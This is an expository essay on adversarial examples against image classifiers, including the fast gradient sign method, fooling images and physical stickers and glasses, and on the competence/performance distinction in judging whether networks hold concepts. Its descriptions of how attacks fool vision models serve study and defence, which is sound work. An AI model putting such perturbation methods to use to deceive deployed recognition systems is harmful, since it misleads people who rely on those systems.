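# Competence and performance in comparing the perceptual failures of neural networks and humans

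## Image classifiers and the images that fool them

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "gibbon" or "container ship". The best classifiers are neural networks, and on some standard collections of photographs they match or beat people. Yet a change that a person would hardly notice can switch a network's label to something absurd. Some researchers conclude from such failures that the network never learned what a panda is. Others reply that a wrong answer can have causes other than missing knowledge. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. It is easy to confuse the question of whether a network sees as humans do with the question of whether it has the concept "panda" at all.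 The answers to both depend on how the failures come about.

### From pixels to confidence

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces a score for each label. Networks trained on the ImageNet challenge set, about 1.3 million labelled photographs, score 1,000 labels. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit so that the right label scores higher.

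A function called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of label $i$ and $p_i$ is its share. If the list had only three labels, with scores of 5 for "panda", 3 for "gibbon" and 1 for "nematode" (a kind of worm), softmax would give them shares of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Engineers call the largest share the network's "confidence", a slightly misleading term. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 100 from all three would leave the percentages unchanged. A confidence of 99 per cent means that one label scores far above the others on the list, but the picture may not closely resemble the training photographs for that label, and the network may not be right 99 times in 100.

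### The panda and the gibbon

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could search for tiny changes to a correctly labelled photograph that made a network mislabel it. The altered picture often fooled other networks too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the famous example. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. When the researchers added a faint pattern, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with only 8.2 per cent confidence, so it did not confidently recognise it as anything. GoogLeNet is long obsolete, but most discussions of the subject still open with this example.

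An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The panda is a type called a *perturbed image*, which is an ordinary picture that has been changed slightly. Attackers usually limit the change by setting a bound, written ε. No colour value of any pixel may then move up or down by more than ε (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*).

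For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit picture can record, after GoogLeNet converts the picture to its own numerical scale. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes that the change does not alter the 8-bit picture. Goodfellow and colleagues made the change in the more precise numbers that go into the network, so the panda and the "gibbon" would be identical if saved as ordinary image files.

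### Why small changes add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the reverse: the networks are too linear. Treat the gibbon score, for simplicity, as a plain weighted sum of the $n$ input numbers. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score the same way, by ε times the size of that weight. If $m$ is the average size of a weight, the total shift is

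$$\Delta = \varepsilon m n$$

With $n$ = 150,528, ε = 0.007 and $m$ = 0.01, the score for "gibbon" rises by about 10.5. The value of $m$ is invented, so this illustrates the mechanism rather than measuring GoogLeNet. If the other scores stay the same, the softmax multiplies the odds of "gibbon" by $e^{10.5}$, or roughly 36,000, raising its probability from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent. No single input changes by more than 0.007, but the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs.

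The effect depends on the direction of each change. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 150,528 values goes up or down, the changes mostly cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.03. This is why a little random grain in a photograph rarely matters, and why training on random grain gives little protection against adversarial changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, the networks still misread 86 to 90 per cent of adversarially perturbed digits, about the same as a network without that training.

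A deep network is of course more than one weighted sum. Close to a given picture, though, it may behave roughly like one, and calculus supplies the effective weights. The *fast gradient sign method*, which produced the gibbon, works out for each input whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's training penalty $J$, and moves that input by ε in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

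Here η is the added pattern, $x$ the picture, $y$ its correct label and θ the network's weights. Computing η takes one pass rather than a long search. The clearest evidence for the argument comes from logistic regression, where the argument is exact because the model is essentially a single weighted sum. The model separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error, but with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, its error rose to 99 per cent. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily.

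Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) calls the formal argument unconvincing. It points out that some linear classifiers do not have the problem, and that the adversarial examples for those that do are unlike the ones that affect deep networks. It proposes instead that adversarial examples exist where the boundary between two labels runs close to the region the data occupy, so that a short step crosses it. The sum above shows one gap in the formal argument. A shift of 10.5 flips the label only if the panda's lead over the gibbon was smaller than that, and the expression εmn does not include the lead.

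A recent theorem does deal with the lead, for convolutional networks with random weights and only two labels. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that the output of such a random network typically starts out small, and that it changes quickly and steadily enough nearby for one gradient step to reverse its sign, with probability at least 95 per cent. The length of the step is of the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input as a vector of $d$ numbers. The whole change, measured as a straight-line distance, is therefore about as large as one typical pixel value.

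The theorem applies to untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function. So at least some of the fragility can come from a network's design rather than from what it learns. Training may remove this fragility or add to it, for instance by teaching the network to use *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the right label in ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse.

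### Confident labels for pictures of nothing

A *fooling image* is a pattern in which people see no familiar object but which a model labels with high confidence. Unlike a perturbed image, it need not begin with a real photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. Their program altered a picture at random, ran it through a network and kept the new version if its confidence score for any label was the highest so far for that label. They report that they had hoped recognisable objects would emerge.

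On AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, pictures evolved pixel by pixel still looked much like television static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only about 22 per cent, but for 45 labels it reached 99 per cent or more. A second method, which favours symmetry and repetition, reached a median of 88 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs. The resulting patterns make some sense once one knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements from such patterns, confidence often fell a little. They took this as a sign that the networks learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects.

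A perturbed image lies just across a boundary from a correctly labelled photograph, whereas a fooling image can lie deep inside the region for its label and far from any photograph. This is possible because a classifier divides up the entire space of possible pictures, and the training photographs fill only a tiny part of it. Fooling images may not need to be evolved, at least if they are small. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit classifier, it gave some digit more than half of the total confidence in 98 per cent of cases. A different type of network, whose units respond only near particular points in the space of pictures, made no such errors, but networks of that type generalise badly to new images.

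Remedies for fooling images have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an extra label for such images. Fifteen rounds of retraining brought no benefit on digits. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly bred images dropped from 88 to 12 per cent. However, the retrained network also gave the extra label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same drawing method. It had learned to detect the style of drawing rather than the absence of a recognisable object.

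In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner groups fooling images with meaningless patches that attackers add to real scenes. Buckner notes that these proved more persistent than early perturbed images such as the panda, some of which could be neutralised by simple image clean-up. They also work in the physical world. Stickers on a stop sign have led a classifier to label it a yield sign, and a printed pair of glasses led a face-recognition network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time.

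### How vulnerable current models remain

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add perturbed images to the training set with their correct labels. This produces a *robust classifier*, one trained to keep its label under small perturbations. The usual test on ImageNet applies AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lets each colour value change by up to 4/255, which is four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for four strong robust classifiers. The weakest correctly classified 71 per cent of unaltered photographs and 42 per cent under attack, while the best correctly classified 80 per cent and 62 per cent.

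All but the weakest of these are above the average for robust classifiers. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected all 30 robust ImageNet models then listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They averaged 73.1 per cent on untouched images and 46.7 per cent under attack, whereas the best ordinary model reached 91.0 per cent on untouched images. Part of that gap is due to the robust models' older or smaller designs, but they still trailed ordinary models of the same or closely related design by 8.5 points on average. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that adversarial training on web-scale data raised the ImageNet record under this kind of attack by 11.4 points.

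Scale reduces these failures even without special training, but slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on images altered in ways that are often plainly visible but leave the object recognisable, such as coloured geometric masks, noise and artistic renderings. They measured how often an alteration made a model mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. This rate fell by about 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data. On their fitted line, the rate drops from about 36 per cent at 1.2 million images to 23 per cent at 22 billion, though some of that drop may be due to model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The best model, DINOv2-G, still failed 10 per cent of the time. The six people they tested on one of the harsher masks stayed above 93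 per cent correct.

Models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language also have this weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested two openly available models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and found that near-imperceptible changes to the images made both less accurate. Llama's drop in accuracy levelled off at around 10 percentage points. Both models are far weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about those systems.

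In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. One reason to hesitate over this conclusion, also found in their paper, is that a deep network, unlike a single weighted sum, can represent a function that resists these attacks, even if ordinary training does not find it. Veerabadran and colleagues mention another, which they credit to the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone. A system may have knowledge that it is limited in how it can show, and this may explain differences between human and machine vision. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph correctly with the same weights it used to label the altered one "gibbon". This leaves open whether a classifier that such an image can fool should be credited with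 having the concept "panda".

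## Competence and performance in the study of minds

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in concrete situations. Ordinary talk is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan in mid-sentence, so a linguist cannot infer the rules directly from what people say. Chomsky proposed instead to describe an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by distraction, slips and limits of memory. Real speakers' performance depends on both their competence and these other factors.

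### A sentence that speakers can build but not follow

People easily understand "The panda slept" and "The panda that the keeper fed slept". Most can't at first follow "The panda that the keeper that the visitors liked fed slept", which applies the same rule again, this time to the keeper. With a pencil, they can work out that the visitors liked the keeper, the keeper fed the panda, and the panda slept. Chomsky called sentences like this grammatical but not "acceptable", his term for sentences that are natural and immediately comprehensible. Grammaticality is a matter of competence, while acceptability is a matter of performance.

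Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limited memory. A reader of the panda sentence must keep two unfinished clauses in mind while reading a third. The reader does not have to do this in "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", where each clause has its verb before the next begins. Chomsky drew on a mathematical result that a device with limited memory can process endless chains of such clauses, but not endless nesting. He also thought that a relative clause inside another relative clause is harder than other kinds of nesting, which a limit on memory alone would not explain. He guessed that the mind has a separate procedure for each type of phrase and cannot easily start a procedure again while it is still running.

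Collins (2023), in *Generative linguistics*, argues against the view that readers stumble because English forbids the second nested clause. Collins replies that such a rule is just the unlimited rule plus a stopping condition, and that the condition would hardly ever apply, since people almost never nest clauses so deeply. The memory explanation places the difficulty outside the grammar, as does the explanation Collins prefers, by Janet Fodor and colleagues. They attribute the difficulty to prosody, the rhythm and grouping of speech. On their account, "The two old giant pandas the keeper my aunt trained feeds sleep through most of the day" should be fairly easy because it falls into three balanced chunks, even though its clauses nest just as deeply.

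Not everyone accepts that people have a grammar separate from their performance. In *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, Christiansen (1994) argued against separating the two and proposed recurrent neural networks, which take in a sentence word by word, as models of how people learn and process language. Collins describes a later view of this kind, on which speakers learn nesting from examples and fail to follow nested sentences that go beyond those examples. He answers that people can interpret a hard nested sentence once someone shows them where each clause begins and ends. This is some evidence for a separate grammar, but people might be reasoning by analogy with simpler sentences, and Collins grants that their judgements alone cannot settle the matter.

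### Infants who drop toys and a chimpanzee who signed

Psychologists who study infants and animals face a harder version of the same problem because they cannot ask their subjects what they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses two cases from this research as models for judging machines.

Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that the toys will fall. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may know it but have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists designed a test in which infants did not have to use their hands. They showed infants of about four and a half months puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under it, and the infants looked longer at the floating object.

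Firestone concludes that the infants knew about gravity all along. This is a generous reading of a difference in looking time, which is itself behaviour, and it assumes that infants look longer at what they do not expect. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, points out that performance supports a conclusion about competence only together with well-supported assumptions about the measuring instrument, the conditions and the system under test. Linguists are in the same position. According to the blog post *Pullum on competence performance* (2015), judgements about sentences are performances too, and their merit is that they are stable, robust and easy to gather.

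The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is the opposite case. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not start to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax with which signers embed and modify phrases. Because his vocal tract could not explain this failure, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. That conclusion is still uncertain, since Nim was one animal and a better way of teaching might have worked.

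Firestone's machine equivalent of Nim is a set of nine convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues trained in 2018 on simple pictures of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The usual explanations for failure despite competence do not apply, because people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. Firestone limits this conclusion to networks of this type, and mentions a different design that did solve such problems, though inefficiently, by brute force.

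### The sceptic's argument

The case against the fooled classifier has this form:

1. The classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon".
2. Anything that had the concept "panda" would not label that picture "gibbon".
3. Therefore the classifier does not have the concept "panda".

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes the first premise. Firestone objects to a related argument, which infers from the same errors that machines process images differently from people, but his objection also applies to premise 2. That premise assumes that anything with a competence will show it. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and fails to understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge. A more careful premise 2 would be that anything with the concept would not label the picture "gibbon" *unless some performance constraint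 interfered*. To reach the conclusion, the sceptic must then add that no constraint interfered, which is a claim about the cause of the error that the error alone cannot establish.

A weaker form of the argument is easier to defend. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call it the robustness strategy. A model with a capability should succeed at every type of task for which that capability is enough. If it fails at one, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere, and we should be less confident that the model has it. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's. Perhaps the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers. The strategy is an *inference to the best explanation*, in which one compares the possible causes of a pattern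 of successes and failures and provisionally accepts the one that best accounts for it.

How much an error should count depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{lacks}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{has}\mid\text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{lacks})}{P(\text{error}\mid\text{has})}\times\frac{P(\text{lacks})}{P(\text{has})}$$

where "has" and "lacks" refer to the concept. Take someone who starts out undecided, and suppose that a network without the concept would mislabel the altered panda 90 per cent of the time. If a network with the concept would do so 5 per cent of the time, the error makes the odds 18 to 1 that the concept is missing. If a network with the concept would do so 80 per cent of the time, the odds are only 9 to 8, and the error is almost worthless as evidence.

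I have invented these figures, but the real disagreement is about which of them is nearer the truth.

A sceptic thinks a system with the concept would rarely make this mistake. A defender can point out that Goodfellow and colleagues designed the picture to cause it, and that a deliberate attack might make a competent system fail too.

Some failures clearly have a better explanation than incapacity. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks called tokens, and the word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues liken this to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

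Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses that very different systems can produce the same outputs. Good output alone therefore does not establish a cognitive competence, and GoogLeNet's correct label for the unaltered panda image is weak evidence that it had the concept of a panda.

### Which failures are auxiliary

Saying that a network "knows" something may assume too much, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. In their view, researchers who study language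 models are quicker to question whether a success shows competence than whether a failure shows its absence. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

*Auxiliary task demands* are things a test requires besides the competence it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether language models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers checked which sentence the models gave the higher probability than when they asked the models which was better English. Answering that question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate ability from tracking grammar.

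Tests on nested clauses provide another example. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects across such clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did at least as well as people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

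*Computational bottlenecks* limit how much processing a model can do before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can refine its internal state for as many steps as the user allows. One test sentence described putting glow sticks into mason jars to make lamps, and needing larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

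In *mechanistic interference*, one process inside a network disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 plus 4 makes 2. A network can develop a general method for such sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it memorised earlier interfere until further training removes them.

Millière and Rathkopf classify a failure by its cause. It counts against the competence if the cause lies in the parts and operations that explain the system's normal success, and it is auxiliary if the cause lies in parts that do not contribute to that success. Applying this criterion requires first specifying which successes the competence is supposed to explain. In the clock-face example, the memorised answers explain the network's success on its training problems, so they count as interference only if the competence in question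 is the ability to solve new ones. For the panda, the classification depends on whether the patterns that flip the label also produce the network's correct answers.

Researchers can also disagree about what belongs to a competence. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or surpass the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lack a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool, such as the ability to run a program. Millière and Rathkopf side with the reply, noting that people must keep count too but can look back at the shuffled alphabet. Someone studying counting, however, would treat the same errors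 as a lack of competence.

### Whether "ideal conditions" can excuse any failure

If competence is what a system could do under ideal conditions, it may seem impossible to show that a network lacks it, because its defender can always say that the conditions were not ideal. Linguists know this complaint well. Collins quotes Behme's charge that Chomsky moved towards "large-scale dismissal of data that are inconvenient for his view". A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) blames the focus on competence for linguists' refusal to see any value in observing how people talk. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the related difficulty that one may need to know which answers are correct before one can say which conditions are ideal.

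Collins answers with the example of Galileo, who worked out how bodies would move without friction or air resistance. Galileo did this to explain real motion, and the last step of his method is to add friction and air resistance back and account for what actually happens. An appeal to memory limits has to account for actual behavior in the same way. Chomsky's explanation and the prosodic explanation both make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Chomsky's implies that nesting should cause trouble where simple chains of clauses do not, while the prosodic explanation implies that balanced chunks should make nesting easier.

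Collins also notes that ignoring friction still leaves a pendulum, while ignoring memory, attention and speech leaves a grammar rather than a speaker. Chomsky's competence is one component of a mind, whereas Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a capacity of the whole system, which makes it more important to specify what "ideal conditions" may change. Those conditions must at least leave the competence itself unchanged. Otherwise a network with random weights would be competent at recognising pandas, because it would recognise them if trained. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a stricter-sounding definition by Harding and Sharadin, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes, but "appropriate" needs defining as much as "ideal" does.

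The infants and Nim are evidence against the charge. In both cases researchers identified an obstacle and removed it, after which the infants gave signs of the knowledge and Nim did not. The distinction therefore led to opposite verdicts, which would be impossible if it excused everything. *Realism and Observation* argues that the distinction also commits linguists to a realistic reading of their theories, on which an inner system exists and they can be wrong about it.

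Researchers can look for that system directly in networks. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes evidence about how a network behaves, what its internal activity encodes, and whether the network uses that information. A *readout*, a simple classifier trained on the activity, can show that information is present. But a powerful readout may learn the task itself, and the network may not use the information the readout detects. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the network's answer changes.

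An experiment can support or refute the claim that a network had information but could not use it. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small recurrent networks on a toy task in which every correct answer is known. The networks made predictions that depended partly on a sum, which they first had to work out from records. Their average error was tiny, but on specially constructed sequences their probabilities were off by as much as about 25 percentage points. Tsiokos then supplied the exact sums. The networks misread them at most twice when each possible value had its own input, but between 10 and 317 times when the sums were given as plain numbers. Both formats carried the same information, so the difference must come from how easily the networks could use it. Some failures remained even with exact sums.

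Someone defending a system's competence can still propose another hidden obstacle after every test. Firestone concedes that Nim might have succeeded on some more accommodating test, and claims only that there is now much less room for superficial explanations. It is therefore fair to call the defense unfalsifiable if the defender merely says that conditions were not ideal, but not if the defender names the constraint, finds evidence of it apart from the error, and predicts what the system will do without it. Anyone who credits GoogLeNet with the concept "panda" must explain the label "gibbon" in this way.

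### Seeing alike and having the concept

Firestone asks how similar human and machine processing are, and in a footnote separates this question from whether machines are "intelligent" or "minded" in some deeper sense. Even among people, seeing as others do and having a particular concept don't always go together. Someone who has never heard of pandas sees much as other people do but lacks the concept of a panda, while someone blind from birth can acquire that concept from books and conversation.

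Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that adds numbers by a general procedure unlike the human one. It would be competent at addition, whereas a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it could not handle new ones. They call the assumption that any departure from the human method shows a lack of genuine competence *mechanistic chauvinism*. They think human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but that a model doesn't have to resemble humans to succeed.

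An experiment that traces a difference between human and machine errors to a performance constraint therefore removes a reason to think that humans and machines see differently. It also weakens the sceptic's second premise, if that premise rests on the claim that people are not fooled, but it does not show that the network has the concept. A difference that remains in every fair test would be evidence that they see differently, though the network might still have the concept.

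How much such a difference matters depends on what the concept requires. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People typically feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If a theory made this discomfort part of belief, no system without it could have beliefs, while under a very loose theory even a chess computer would have them. Similarly, people who have the concept "panda" still recognize the panda after the change that fooled GoogLeNet. Deciding whether this ability is part of having the concept or only a result of having human eyes requires an account of the concept.

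## Differences in what humans and machines can see

People who still recognise the panda may never have seen the change that fooled GoogLeNet. The network received exact pixel values, but a person views the image on a screen that may round those values off, and the eye then blurs much of the remaining detail. Human vision is sharp and colourful at the centre of gaze but blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edges, whereas a network can receive the same detail across the whole picture.

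Firestone uses these facts to argue that a machine's response to changes people can't see doesn't show that the two process information differently. If the eye filters a change out, the mind never gets to process it, and people might respond to some of the same patterns "if only we were permitted to see them". Firestone is answering researchers who described adversarial changes as "invisible to the human eye" and concluded that people and machines must process information in astonishingly different ways.

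According to this input argument, the eye is a performance constraint on people. If so, people should begin to make the network's mistakes when an attacker designs a perturbation that survives the eye's blur.

### Perturbations designed to get past the eye

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They put a layer that models the retina in front of ten convolutional networks. The layer blurs each point of a picture in proportion to its angle from the centre of gaze, up to a cap. They set the amount of blur from measurements of the macaque visual system and the viewer's distance to the screen. Five of the ten networks had trained with the layer, and they scored about three to five points lower on ImageNet than the same designs without it.

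The researchers then applied the fast gradient sign method repeatedly, in small steps, to push all ten networks towards the same wrong answer, such as "dog" for a cat. They attacked ten at once because nobody can read the weights of a human brain, and a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. The resulting pictures fooled two other networks, which were not used to make them, between 57 and 89 per cent of the time. Elsayed and colleagues set the bound ε at 32 of the 255 brightness levels so that people would notice the change but, given enough time, still name the object correctly.

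Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a fifth of a second of flickering patterns to cut short further processing. They pressed one of two buttons to classify each picture as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can show up as extra mistakes. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which these networks cannot do.

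Any visible overlay might make a picture harder to read, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the object, and it changed the two additional networks' answers at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

People made more mistakes when the pattern was upright than when it was flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, present these data again as their first experiment and report that the upright pattern raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points (a 95 per cent confidence interval). *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the fall in accuracy as roughly 10 per cent. Participants took up to three of the tests each, and they were less accurate with the upright pattern in only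 61 of the 91 cases.

In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with ε raised to 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. Poor picture quality alone would not explain this, since a degraded aeroplane looks no more like a dog than a cat. The bias was clear in quick answers but no longer significant in the slowest third.

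Firestone takes the experiment to support the input argument, because a limit on an early, peripheral stage reduced a difference that others had attributed to central processing. But the experiment also used ten networks instead of one, a larger perturbation than usual and a very short viewing time, so it does not isolate the effect of the retina layer. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the layer mattered, partly because one perturbed cat looked less like a dog when they left the layer out. In later work, Veerabadran and colleagues found the layer "not essential" and could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it. Their perturbations also had to remain effective under random rotation, shifting and shrinking, which may have had some of the same effect as the retina layer.

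### Bias with unlimited time

With ε at 32, a perturbation might hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues found some sign of this when they gave 50 people unlimited time on the cat-and-dog test. The participants got 13.5 per cent of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9 per cent of the flipped controls.

Three experiments therefore used smaller changes, at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. On each trial, two versions of the same photograph stayed on the screen until the participant chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its original content could not affect the choice. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column of the table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals across all four sizes of change.

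| Experiment | The two versions (examples) | People | Choices in the networks' direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to networks; the same cat perturbed to look less like one | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat"; the same omelette with that pattern flipped left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat"; the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

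The question in Experiment 2 is natural, but a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In Experiment 3, the two patterns have the same strength, although the unflipped one distorts the picture more visibly. A separate test indicated that people were not choosing based on this distortion. The result of Experiment 4 is the hardest to explain in other ways, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. Its weakness is that which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is a strange question, and people may interpret it in different ways.

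The bias grew with ε but was already reliable at ε = 2. At that level in Experiment 4, people chose in the predicted direction on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the pictures did so on 85.3 per cent. One way to compare these figures is to suppose that the perturbation decides the choice on a share $s$ of trials and that the rest are coin tosses. If $P$ is the rate of predicted choices, then

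$$P = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = 2P - 1$$

This gives 4 per cent for people and about 71 per cent for the network. People probably don't choose in exactly this way, but the calculation shows the size of the gap better than comparing 52 with 85.

Pictures that swayed a network more also tended to sway people more, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29. When participants had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at ε = 16. In a fifth experiment, with 396 people, participants clearly preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks to those made with convolutional networks. Self-attention networks compare distant parts of a picture directly, and their perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

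So at least some small perturbations reach the mind and push it slightly in the same direction as they push a network. This counts against the claim that people and machines share no sensitivity to these patterns. It also suggests that the eye's limits explain less of the remaining gap, although blur may still weaken a pattern that gets through. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a little of the gap to occasional inattention. They also suggest that networks learn from poorer data than people do, train only to classify, represent three-dimensional objects poorly and mostly lack feedback connections.

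### Changes that people see and ignore

Poor eyesight can plausibly explain why people and machines respond differently to a change only if people have trouble seeing it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested how large a change must be for people to notice it. They showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each had been altered. Participants missed most changes at ε = 1 and 2, but spotted most from ε = 4 and more than 80 per cent at ε = 8. Two ordinary classifiers named the species correctly in 74 and 77 per cent of unaltered photographs, but in less than 0.2 per cent at ε = 1.

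The two ends of this scale need different explanations. At ε = 1 the network fails on a change that most people cannot find even when they look for it, so the limits of their eyes may well explain why they aren't fooled. At ε = 8 most people can see that something is wrong with the picture. Redgrave and Czajka did not ask their participants to name the bird, but at ε = 16 the participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' study saw the disturbance, treated it as irrelevant, and named objects with few errors.

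Other attacks are plainly visible to people, such as stickers on a stop sign. Firestone mentions a model turtle that classifiers labelled "jigsaw puzzle" after its shell acquired a puzzle-like texture, and Elsayed and colleagues describe a sticker that makes networks answer "toaster" and has features that look like a toaster to people too. In such cases people can often see what caused the error. They see a turtle with an odd shell, and the resolution of the human eye doesn't explain why the network does not.

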